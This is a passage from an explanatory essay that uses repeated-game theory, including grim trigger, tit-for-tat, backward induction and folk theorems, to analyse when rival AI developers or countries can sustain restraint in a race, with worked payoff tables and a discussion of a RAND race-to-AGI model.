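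Payoffs are "continuous at infinity" if what happens far enough in the future makes almost no difference to the total. Dall'Ara notes that this holds whenever players discount and yearly payoffs stay within fixed limits. A model of AI development in which profits compound for ever may break the second condition. With δ = 0.9, payoffs that grew by more than about 11 per cent a year would grow faster than discounting reduces them, and the principle could fail. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) gives a proof without discounting, but only for a restricted class of strategies.

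The modeller takes one history at a time and adds to each cell of the yearly table the discounted value of what follows if everyone then keeps to the strategies. The prescribed choices must be a Nash equilibrium of the resulting table. Always racing on both sides meets this condition, because a single year of restraint lowers a developer's payoff by 1 and changes nothing afterwards. More generally, repeating an equilibrium of the stage game every year is subgame-perfect, so every repeated race built on the prisoner's dilemma has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody ever shows restraint.

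### Tit-for-tat fails the test

Tit-for-tat means restraining first and then copying the rival's last choice. The strategy became famous through its success in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournament for computer programs. It looks like a sensible policy for a developer willing to hold back as long as its rival does.

Suppose B plays tit-for-tat. Since B's next move depends only on A's last one, A has to compare just three plans. Restraining every year and racing every year are worth the same as against the grim trigger, 30 and 14 when δ = 0.9. The third plan is to race and restrain in alternate years, which produces 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This stream repeats itself two years later, so its value W satisfies W = 5 + δ²W, and W = 5/(1−δ²), or about 26.3. Alternating is the more tempting way to cheat, and restraint is at least as good when

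3/(1−δ) ≥ 5/(1−δ²), or 3(1+δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3

Tit-for-tat on both sides is therefore a Nash equilibrium for any δ of at least 2/3, and both developers restrain every year. To find out whether it is subgame-perfect, the modeller has to check what happens after every history. The two strategies depend only on what happened in the previous year, so the infinitely many histories fall into four groups. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) uses the same kind of grouping to write strategies as small machines with a few internal states, which an artificial agent with limited memory can follow.

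*After mutual restraint*, or at the start, both restrain and A gets 3 a year. If A races once and then returns to tit-for-tat, the two developers take turns racing, because each copies the other's last move, and A gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. As in the comparison above, A follows the strategy if δ is at least 2/3.

After A has raced alone, A should restrain while B retaliates. They then keep taking turns, so A gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, worth 5δ/(1−δ²). If A races again instead, both race from then on, which is worth 1/(1−δ) to A. A accepts the retaliation if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/4.

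After B has raced alone, A is supposed to retaliate. Retaliating gives A payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1−δ²). If A restrains instead, both developers return to mutual restraint, which is worth 3/(1−δ) to A. Retaliating is at least as good only if 5 ≥ 3(1+δ), which means δ ≤ 2/3.

*After mutual racing*, both should race for ever, and each earns 1/(1−δ). If A restrains once instead, B copies that restraint the next year while A copies B's racing, and they keep alternating. A then gets 0, 5, 0, 5, and so on. Continuing to race is at least as good for A only if 1 + δ ≥ 5δ, which means δ ≤ 1/4.

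| Last year | A's choice under tit-for-tat | Value at δ = 0.9 of following it | Value at δ = 0.9 of departing once | A follows it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrained | Restrain | 30 | 26.3 | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Only A raced | Restrain | 23.7 | 10 | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Only B raced | Race | 26.3 | 30 | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| Both raced | Race | 10 | 23.7 | δ ≤ 1/4 |

No value of δ meets all four conditions. A developer must be patient enough to restrain in the first place, which requires δ of at least 2/3, but impatient enough to keep racing after mutual racing, which requires δ of at most 1/4. If δ is above 2/3, the developer also would not retaliate after a lone breach. At δ = 0.9, A gets 30 from forgiving B and only 26.3 from punishing B, so the threat that keeps B restrained is not credible, just like the embargo threat.

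A single departure is not always the best one. After mutual racing, A would do even better by restraining for two years in a row. B copies A's restraint in the second year, and both restrain from then on. This is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 23.7 for restraining once. The principle guarantees only that if any departure raises a player's payoff, some single departure does too, and one such departure is enough to reject tit-for-tat.

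Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* describes tit-for-tat as subgame-perfect at a single value of the discount factor, but most prisoner's dilemmas have no such value. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) derive the exact conditions in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma and Associated Games*. The payoffs for racing alone and restraining alone must add up to the same total as the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing. In the running example they do not, because 5 + 0 is not equal to 3 + 1. If racing alone paid 4 instead of 5, tit-for-tat would be subgame-perfect at δ = 1/3 and at no other value. Even then, every course of action would be an equally good reply to tit-for-tat, so a developer would have no positive reason to follow it.

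The underlying fault is that a developer playing tit-for-tat ignores its own past conduct. If A restrained last year, B will now restrain, whatever B did. A therefore faces the same prospects after mutual restraint as after B has raced alone, but under tit-for-tat A restrains in the first case and races in the second. Both can be best responses only if they are worth the same to A, which requires δ = 2/3. Comparing the two histories in which A raced gives δ = 1/4 in the same way.

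Kalai and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strategy that reacts only to what the other developer has done. If one developer uses such a strategy, and the pair of strategies remains subgame-perfect as the other's discount factor varies over some range, however narrow, then both developers race every year. Since nobody knows a rival's discount factor exactly, simply matching the rival cannot support restraint in this model. The result doesn't apply to the grim trigger, because a developer that follows it also races after its own breach.

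## Races with a known final year

A developer that follows the grim trigger deters its rival by threatening years of racing after a breach. If both know when the race ends, that threat is useless in the last year, because no years follow it. Whether it works earlier depends on what both expect to happen at the end. Game theorists therefore solve such a race by backward induction. They find the equilibrium of the last year, use its value as the future payoff when solving the year before, and repeat this until they reach the first year.

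### Ten years of the running example

Suppose the running example lasts exactly ten years. In the last year, a developer's choice can't change what it has already earned, so it faces the same decision after each of the 262,144 possible histories. Racing gains a developer 2 if its rival restrains and 1 if its rival races, so both race after every history, and each gets 1.

In the ninth year, each payoff is that year's payoff plus δ × 1 for the year to come. With δ = 0.9, the table becomes:

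| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3.9, 3.9 | 0.9, 5.9 |
| **A races** | 5.9, 0.9 | 1.9, 1.9 |

Racing still gains 2 or 1, so both race again. In the eighth year, payoffs from later years add 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 to every payoff, which again changes no best response.

The same proof works for any known number of years. Suppose both developers race from year k+1 onwards, whatever has happened before. Their choices in year k then have no effect on later payoffs, so the future adds the same constant to every cell of the payoff matrix, and racing is still each developer's only best response in year k. Since both race in the last year after every history, they also race in every earlier year after every history. Each step leaves only one possibility, so this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each developer earns about 6.5 over the ten years, compared with 19.5 if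 both had chosen restraint.

*Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) solves the two-period case with the same four payoffs. MIT OpenCourseWare states the general theorem that if the stage game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, any finite number of repetitions also has only one, which repeats the stage-game equilibrium every time. Equilibrium play in each year of a hundred-year race is therefore the same as in a two-year race.

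A known final year also prevents a country from building a reputation for punishing racing. Suppose A and B play the embargo game once a year for ten years. B would like to impose an embargo in the first year to deter A from racing in the other nine. But B will accept A's racing in the last year whatever it did before, so an embargo in the ninth year has no deterrent effect. B therefore accepts racing in the ninth year too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, discusses the best-known version of this problem, the chainstore paradox, in which a chain of shops faces a new competitor in one town after another.

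Racing every year is nevertheless not the best reply to every strategy. If B follows the grim trigger for ten years, A's best reply is to restrain for nine years and race in the tenth. At δ = 0.9, this is worth about 20.3 to A, compared with 10.5 for racing from the start. But B, expecting this, would race in the ninth year, and A would then do better to race in the eighth.

Even the weaker test of Nash equilibrium excludes restraint here. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, every Nash equilibrium of the finite game has both players defecting in every round. In the last year in which either developer restrains, that developer could gain at least 1 by racing instead. Its rival could not punish it afterwards, because the rival is already going to race in every remaining year. Subgame perfection adds a restriction only on what developers would do after histories that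 never arise. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a Nash equilibrium may include some cooperation after such histories, while a subgame-perfect one may not.

### A two-year race with a lead

The following two-year race changes the running example by giving a developer that races in the first year a head start in the second. Restraint here means careful work, which advances a developer by 1 step. Racing advances it by 2 steps, reduces its payoff by 0.5 and adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for both. After the second year, the developer that is ahead takes a prize worth 10, and a tie splits it. A disaster in the first year ends the race. Payoffs are not discounted, to keep the sums short.

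Backward induction now has to solve the last year separately for each possible lead. Suppose first that the two are level.

| Level at the start of year two | B careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 8.5 |
| **A races** | 8.5, 0 | 3.55, 3.55 |

A developer that races alone wins the prize unless there is a disaster, so it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5. If both race, the probability of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and each expects 0.81 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.55. Racing is each developer's best response whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and both race.

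Now suppose A is 1 step ahead.

| A leads by 1 at the start of year two | B careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 10, 0 | 4.5, 4 |
| **A races** | 8.5, 0 | 7.6, −0.5 |

If A is careful, B should race, because it can catch up. If B races, A should race too, to stay ahead. But if A races, B cannot catch up and should be careful to save its 0.5, and if B is careful, A has no reason to take risks. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, so each developer must randomize, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between racing and being careful.

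If A races with probability p, B gets 0 from careful work and 4(1−p) − 0.5p from racing, which are equal when p = 8/9, or about 0.89. If B races with probability q, A gets 10 − 5.5q from careful work and 8.5 − 0.9q from racing, which are equal when q = 1.5/4.6, or about 0.33. At these probabilities, A's expected payoff is about 8.2 and B's is 0. The leader races far more often than the follower because the follower's attempt to catch up is unprofitable only if the leader is very likely to race.

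When A leads by 2, both are careful, and A gets 10 and B gets 0. Even if only B raced, A would finish 1 step ahead, so racing would just lower B's payoff by 0.5. Careful work gives A 10 if B is careful and 9 if B races, while racing gives A 8.5 and 7.6. The chance of a disaster in the second year is 19 per cent when the two are level, about 12 per cent when one leads by 1, and zero when one leads by 2.

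Both developers start the first year level, and these values stand in for their expected payoffs from the second year. If both are careful, or if both race and no disaster happens, they stay level and each expects 3.55 from the second year. If only A races and no disaster happens, A has a lead of 1, worth 8.21, so racing alone is worth 0.9 × 8.21 − 0.5, or about 6.89. If both race, each expects 0.81 × 3.55 − 0.5, or about 2.38. A lead of 2 cannot arise in one year from a level start, but it would matter if one developer began ahead.

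| Year one | B careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3.55, 3.55 | 0, 6.89 |
| **A races** | 6.89, 0 | 2.38, 2.38 |

Both race again. Each expects a payoff of 2.38, less than half of the 5 that each would get if both were careful in both years. The chance of a disaster over the two years is 34 per cent.

A rule enforced in only one of the years recovers less than half of the loss. If it requires careful work in the first year, the developers race in the second and expect 3.55. If it requires careful work in the second year, a lead of 1 is certain to win, so the first-year table matches the one for a level second year. The developers then race in the first year and again expect 3.55.

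### When restraint survives to the end

Both examples unravel because the last year has only one equilibrium for any given history, so the developers cannot use that year to reward restraint or punish racing. Raising the danger can change this. If each racer in the two-year race added a 50 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone from a level start in the second year would be worth 4.5, less than the 5 from both being careful. Against a rival that races, racing would still be better, worth 0.75 compared with 0 for being careful. The last year would then be a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both are careful and another in which both race. If the developers expect the careful one, racing alone in the first year is worth only 0.75, so being careful in both years is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

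In that case careful work in the last year is already an equilibrium. A second equilibrium of the stage game can also support restraint in a year when restraint is not itself an equilibrium. In the running example at m = 1.5, with the added danger that turns it into chicken, mutual restraint gives each developer 3. A developer that races alone gets 3.5 and its rival gets −1.5. Chicken has three equilibria, and the one in which each developer races with probability one half gives each an expected payoff of 0.75.

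In a two-year race, the developers can plan to hold back in the first year. If both do, or if both race, they play this equilibrium in the last year. If only one races in the first year, it has to hold back in the last year while the other races. With δ = 0.9, a developer that holds back in the first year expects 3 + 0.9 × 0.75, or about 3.7, and one that races alone expects 3.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.15. The punishment is credible because it is an equilibrium of the last year. The danger of disaster makes first-year restraint possible even though both developers know when the race ends.

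Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, a long enough race with a known end has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come as close as one likes to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the simplest version, each player has two stage-game equilibria that give it different payoffs, and the threat of playing the worse one deters it from deviating. In an example from Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, two players cooperate, earning 3 each per round, until the last two rounds, when they play the better stage-game equilibrium, worth 2 each per round. Over ten rounds each earns 28, compared with at most 20 from playing only stage-game equilibria.

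With three or more players, a single player that can gain or lose at the end may be enough to make threats against the others credible. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, gives an example in which only player 3 has two stage-game equilibrium payoffs, 2 and 3. The threat of the lower payoff makes player 3 willing to act against its immediate interest just before the end. This lets the others reward or punish player 2, and control over players 2 and 3 provides a threat against player 1. Player 2's payoff can vary only in games of at least 5 rounds, and player 1's only in games of at least 19. Smith also proves that when no such chain of threats reaches a player, that player gets its only stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts. This result applies to both developers in the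 running example.

The threat can also come from something that follows the race. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) treats any repeated game as a finite one followed by an "end-game", and shows that the outcomes players can sustain depend on whether the end-game contains a severe enough threat. Suppose that after ten years of the running example, A and B decide whether to put their AI systems under a joint body. If both join, each gets 4, and if neither joins, each gets 1. If only one joins, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is a stag hunt, so the threat to stay out after a breach is credible. A developer that races in the tenth year gains 2 but loses 3 in the end-game, a loss worth 2.7 at δ = 0.9. Restraint therefore holds in all ten years.

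This depends on the developers still needing each other when the race is over. In the two-year race, the leader takes everything, so it has no reason to join. The threat may also fail because, after a breach, both developers would still be better off joining and might agree to overlook it. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, study which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate in this way.

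### A date that everyone knows

Nobody knows when the race to build advanced AI will end, but a treaty can set its own end date. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. If each year of the pause were a round of the running example and racing went unpunished after the restart, both countries would race in the final year and, by backward induction, in every earlier year.

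Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a reason to think that the end of a pause is a poor time to cheat, whereas in the running example it is the best time. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months of secret work to catch a paused leader if it begins cheating at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it begins two years in, because its computing power has kept growing. If it begins when less time than that remains, the leader resumes work before the follower can catch up. However, Gan does not solve the whole pause by backward induction. His game covers one review date at a time, and its payoffs assume that more of the pause remains than the follower needs to catch up.

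Unravelling requires the end date to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) shows that a tiny gap in what players know about each other's knowledge is enough to allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even when they are certain of the number of rounds to within a fixed margin and, with probability close to 1, know it exactly.

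Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when their deadlines are so strongly correlated that the end is almost common knowledge, though neither result guarantees it. This setup is closer to the position of AI developers, who each have a private forecast of when the race will be decided.

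### Rationality that everyone can count on

In the tenth year of the running example, a developer needs to know only its own payoffs to see that it should race. In the ninth, it must also believe that its rival will race next year whatever happens this year. The reasoning for the first year requires a chain of nine such steps. If A restrains in the first year, B learns that at least one of these steps has failed for A, and Reny's objection to subgame perfection applies. The economist Ken Binmore raised a similar objection to backward induction in 1987.

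Kreps and colleagues supposed that B gives a small probability to A being a player that can only follow tit-for-tat. A rational A then gains by imitating tit-for-tat, since one unprovoked breach would reveal that it is rational and both would race from then on. This gives B a reason to hold back too. The number of rounds in which either player races has an upper limit that depends on the probability B gives to tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game.

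In the running example without discounting, if B believes there is a one-in-ten chance that A plays tit-for-tat, the proof guarantees restraint only while more than 63 years remain, and only in equilibria where no other equilibrium would be better for both developers. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose. Even if B were certain that A played tit-for-tat, the formula would allow racing in the last nine years, although B would actually race only in the last. But at a probability of one in ten, the theorem does not guarantee restraint at any point in an AI race that developers expect to last ten years.

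Doubts about a rival's payoffs have a weaker effect. If each developer suspects the other might prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, restraint can last until the final few years. But both developers must have this doubt, and even then there are also equilibria without lasting restraint.

Developers may also forgo small gains. Over ten undiscounted years against a rival playing the grim trigger, a developer earns 30 by restraining throughout and 32 by racing only in the last year. A developer content to come within an average of 0.2 a year of its best payoff would restrain to the end. Benoît and Krishna report the standard criticism that a gain can be small on average but large compared with the payoffs that remain. In the final year, racing earns 5 instead of 3.

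### Payoffs that change from year to year

Identical yearly payoffs simplify the proof, but unravelling does not require them. If the stakes of the running example doubled every year, each year would still be a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers would still race every year. In the two-year race, the second year's payoffs depend on what happened in the first, and this strengthens the temptation to race because a lead is valuable. A link between years can also discourage racing. At δ = 0.9, if racing alone in the first of two years caused a developer to lose more than about 2.2 in the second, for instance because regulators restricted it, that loss would outweigh the immediate gain of 2.

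Cooperation can also unravel in a race without a final year. Benoît and Krishna describe an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and a lone defector gets 5. The discount factor falls towards one half over time, and nobody ever cooperates in equilibrium, even if it begins very close to 1. Eventually the players value future cooperation too little to give up the gain of 3 from defecting, and cooperation unravels backwards from that point as it would from a final year. If a lone defector gets 4 instead, cooperation is possible, provided the discount factor falls slowly enough.

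## Races with no known end: when restraint holds

Backward induction starts from a known last year. If the developers cannot tell which year will be the last, a breach always risks further years of retaliation, and the grim trigger may deter it. Whether it does depends on how the developers weigh those years against one year's gain from racing while the others hold back.

### How patient the developers must be

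With δ = 0.9, the grim trigger makes restraint worth 30 to a developer and immediate racing worth 14. To find the lowest δ at which the threat works, let T be the payoff from racing alone, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual racing. In the running example these are 5, 3 and 1. Restraint for ever is worth R/(1−δ). A developer that races now gets T this year and P in every later year, so restraint is at least as good when

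R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

In the running example the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. A developer that breaches gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint holds if the developers care at least as much about all the later years together as about this one.

This comparison covers only the subgames that follow unbroken restraint. In every other subgame both developers race forever, which is an equilibrium for any δ. So it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both developers to play grim trigger exactly when δ is at least 0.5.

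The threat can fail in the punishment subgames even when it would deter a breach. Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example in which a player loses 2 a year by carrying out the punishment and only 1 by giving in. The running example has the same problem at m = 1.5, where the danger of racing turns the game into chicken. A developer that breaches gets 3.5 once, and if its rival then races forever, the most it can get is −1.5 a year. A δ of at least 0.1 is enough to deter this, so the grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium. But once both are racing, each gets −2 a year and could get −1.5 by holding back, so neither would carry out the threat.

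Smaller dangers make restraint easier to sustain. As long as m is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is credible, and the threshold is (2−m)/(4+m). This threshold falls from 0.5 without danger to 0.33 at m = 0.5, and approaches 0.2 as m nears 1.

In the contest for a prize of 100, each developer spends 25 in equilibrium and earns 25. If they agree to spend 10 each, R is 40, T is about 46.8 and P is 25, so the threshold for δ is about 0.31. A smaller cut in spending requires less patience, so developers too impatient to stop may still be patient enough to slow down. An agreement to spend 20 each holds at any δ above about 0.10, while an agreement to spend 1 each needs a δ of about 0.57.

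Under the grim trigger, a single accidental breach would end restraint permanently. At δ = 0.9, both developers' payoffs would fall from 30 to 10. A shorter punishment would limit that loss, but developers would have to be more patient for it to sustain restraint.

### An end date that nobody knows

Suppose that the race ends each year with probability h, and that the winner then takes a final prize W. If only one developer races in the final year, it wins with probability p. If both make the same choice that year, each wins with probability one half. If the race were certain to continue, developers would give next year's payoff 95 per cent of the weight of this year's. Because it continues with probability 1−h, the discount factor is δ = 0.95(1−h).

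If both restrain, each expects 3 + hW/2 a year. If both race, each expects 1 + hW/2. The prize adds the same amount in both cases, so mutual racing still costs each developer 2 a year compared with mutual restraint, and a larger prize does nothing to make the punishment harsher. It does make a breach more tempting. Besides the usual gain of 2, a developer that races alone raises its chance of winning from one half to p if this turns out to be the final year, which is worth hW(p − 1/2). Restraint holds if the later losses are at least as large as the immediate gain:

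2δ/(1−δ) ≥ 2 + hW(p − 1/2)

Multiplying by 1−δ and rearranging gives

4δ − 2 ≥ (1−δ)hW(p − 1/2)

The punishment is credible for any prize, since a developer that restrained while its rival raced would lose 1 and also lower its chance of winning. For p = 0.9, the largest prize compatible with restraint is:

| Chance that the race ends in a given year | Average length of the race | δ | Largest prize |
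|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.855 | 245 |
| 20% | 5 years | 0.76 | 54 |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 0.665 | 16 |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 0.57 | 4 |

If the race has more than about a 47 per cent chance of ending each year, δ is below 0.5 and the developers cannot sustain mutual restraint even without a prize.

Short timelines undermine restraint in two ways. They leave fewer years to punish a breach, and they make the breach itself more likely to decide who wins. With a prize of 50 and a 10 per cent chance each year that the race ends, a developer that races alone gains 4 now and loses 11.8 later. At 40 per cent, it gains 10 now and loses about 2.7 later. Restraint depends on what the developers believe h, the yearly chance that the race ends, to be, so a shared forecast that AGI is much closer than they thought could end their restraint even if nothing else had changed.

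People who expect a decisive winner usually imagine a prize far larger than a few years of ordinary profit. With W = 1,000, restraint holds only if the chance of the race ending is below about 4.4 per cent a year, so the race must last more than 22 years on average. Reducing the advantage of a one-year lead makes restraint much easier to sustain. If a lone racer's chance of winning were 60 per cent instead of 90, every prize in the table would be four times as large.

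An uncertain end does not always prevent unravelling. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, distinguishes a constant chance of ending from an end at some uncertain date before a fixed deadline. Suppose everyone agrees that the race is equally likely to end in any of the next nine years. Its average length is five years, the same as if it had a constant 20 per cent chance of ending each year. But if it reaches the ninth year, both developers know that year is the last, and restraint unravels by backward induction from there. With a constant chance, the developers face the same prospects however long the race has lasted.

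Experimenters use a constant chance of ending for this reason. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The winner gets a prize of 100. Unlike in the running example, unsafe development moves a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, and the steps accumulate. With the same prize and chance of ending, the developers in the running example would show restraint only if a lone racer's chance of winning were at most about 72 per cent.

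### RAND's race to AGI

In their RAND report, Abraham and colleagues add a shared danger to a race of this kind. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A, the value of having AGI first. The other receives a payoff B, the value of adopting AGI after another country has built it. If both countries choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

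Let M be the average of A and B, and let G = (1/2 − x)(A − B) be the expected gain from getting ahead. With "restrains" for the baseline pace and "races" for the accelerated one, a country's expected payoffs are:

| | Other country restrains | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrains** | M | M − G − c |
| **Races** | M + G − c | M − c |

A player that races against a rival that restrains itself gains G and loses c. If the rival races, the player loses c either way, so racing is better by G. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when G is greater than c, and a stag hunt (called a coordination game in the report) when c is greater than G. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, then G = 24, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c = 10 and a stag hunt when c = 30.

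The report's technical appendix considers whether other games are possible. Restraint would be the best response to either choice only if the slower country were more likely to win, which the appendix treats as unrealistic. Chicken requires c to be negative, so that reckless development benefits everyone. The appendix also describes a route to chicken in which the second country gets the larger payoff and the slower country is more likely to finish first, but G is then positive again, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

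These results depend on when the countries incur c. In the payoff tables, both incur it whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country builds AGI first. If c applied only when an accelerated programme won, a country facing a racing rival could reduce the danger by holding back. With the numbers above, the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma for c below 30 and a stag hunt for c between 30 and 120. Above 120, each country would hold back whatever the other did, which cannot happen in the published tables.

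The repeated version, which the report calls the temporal race to AGI, plays this game in rounds. AGI arrives in each round with probability h (Abraham and colleagues write p for the chance, 1 − h, that it does not). When it arrives, the countries receive the payoffs in the table and the game ends. In every other round they collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. These are C each if both restrain, D each if both race, F for a country that races alone and E for the country it leaves behind. There is no other discounting. On average, (1−h)/h rounds pass without AGI, so a country that expects the same pair of choices throughout expects

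payoff when AGI arrives + (1−h)/h × interim return

The first case in the report has no history. Each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

G − c < (1−h)/h × (C − F)

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, but this is true only if C is greater than F. If racing alone brings better products in the meantime, a longer wait makes restraint harder, because the racing country gets that advantage in more rounds. This is the case in the running example, where racing alone has a payoff of 5 against 3.

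In the second case both countries follow the grim trigger, and restraint holds if

c + (1−h)/h × (C − D) > hG + (1−h)(F − D)

The left side is what the deviator loses by breaching. Both countries will be racing when AGI arrives, so the deviator bears c in full, and until then each round yields D instead of C. The right side is what the deviator gains, which is G if AGI arrives in the round of the breach and otherwise one round of F instead of D.

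Even if the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, repetition helps. The condition is then c > hG, whereas a single decision requires c > G. With G = 24 and c = 10, the single decision is a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated race restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI is below about 42 per cent a round. Other interim returns change this range:

| Interim returns | Chance of AGI per round at which restraint holds |
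|---|---|
| C = 3, D = 1, F = 5 (as in the running example) | Below about 43% |
| Equal whatever the countries choose | Below about 42% |
| C = 1, D = 2, F = 3 | Between about 16% and 28% |

When AGI is almost certain to arrive in the next round, the condition reduces to the one for a single decision. When it is very unlikely to, the payoffs from the waiting rounds outweigh everything else. Abraham and colleagues therefore find that long timelines make cooperation stable as long as C is greater than D. In the last row of the table, D is greater, and long timelines make restraint harder to sustain because the countries would give up better products for many rounds to avoid a danger that comes only at the end. Whether C or D is greater for AI is an empirical question. Faster development usually means better products sooner, but accidents and duplicated spending reduce what both sides earn from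 it.

The report checks the punishment only in a footnote, which assumes that a country prefers racing to holding back when its rival will race forever. This is true if G + (1−h)/h × (D − E) is positive, which is the case whenever D is at least as large as E. According to the footnote, dropping the assumption would not change the conclusions. However, it would matter for subgame perfection, because a country that would rather hold back while its rival races will not carry out the grim trigger, so the threat is not credible, as in chicken.

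Even when both countries believe the risk outweighs the first-mover advantage, each still wants to race if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend ways to share information and verify commitments. These measures matter even more in the repeated race, because a country can punish only the racing it detects.

Among the limits that Abraham and colleagues list, the fixed chance of AGI matters most for the repeated result. They suggest that this chance may rise as knowledge accumulates, which would make restraint harder to sustain with each round and give countries that foresee this less reason to restrain now. In their model, racing improves a country's odds of being first but doesn't bring AGI closer. If racing also shortened the race, a breach would be more likely to decide the race at once, but retaliation would cut short the years of interim returns.

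The model also assumes that both countries have the same payoffs, information and view of the risk, and that they move simultaneously. It leaves out companies and third states. The report adds that the second country may do better than the first, and that an accident caused by haste could provoke a public backlash and slow the country that had raced ahead. The report does not estimate A, B or c, so it shows which quantities matter but not which side of the threshold the real race is on.

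### How many outcomes an equilibrium allows

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are only two of the possible outcomes of a race with no known end. The folk theorem describes the full range. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, shows that players who are patient enough can sustain any average payoffs that are better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They do so by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently after a breach. The grim trigger is the simplest case. According to Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Friedman was concerned only with Nash equilibrium, but his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

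Fudenberg and Maskin extend the range to any feasible payoffs above each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that defends itself as well as it can. In their proof for two players, both follow the agreed plan until one deviates. Each then plays the action that hurts the other most for a fixed number of periods, after which they return to the plan. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but short enough that a player would rather sit through it than restart it. If the players are patient enough, some length meets both requirements.

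In a prisoner's dilemma the extension adds nothing, because, as MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the one-shot equilibrium already gives each player its minimax payoff. It matters in the contest for a prize of 100, where each developer earns 25 in the one-shot equilibrium but can earn no more than 0 if its rival spends 100. Patient developers could therefore be in an equilibrium in which each spends 45 every year and earns only 5. Neither would cut its spending alone, because the other would respond by spending even more. Repetition can therefore also sustain a worse race than the one-shot model predicts.

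With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the others be able to reward those who carry out a punishment without rewarding the offender. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below 1/4, however patient the players are, because anyone who punishes another suffers just as much. Three labs that cared only about a shared catastrophe would be in a similar position.

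In the running example, sufficiently patient developers can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 each. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. For example, B could restrain every year while A repeats a cycle of restraining for two years and racing for three. B would average 1.2 a year and A would average 4.2. This plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at δ = 0.95 if both would race forever after any departure from it, because B would get only 1 a year by refusing its part. B's restraint is its best response to the plan, though an outside observer might take it for weakness or virtue.

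The developers could also take turns, with A racing alone one year and B the next. The developer whose turn it is to hold back gets 0 now and 5 the following year. It accepts this if 5δ/(1−δ²) ≥ 1/(1−δ), which means δ ≥ 1/4. For δ between 1/4 and 1/2, developers are too impatient for mutual restraint but can still take turns instead of both racing every year.

### Does the theory predict anything?

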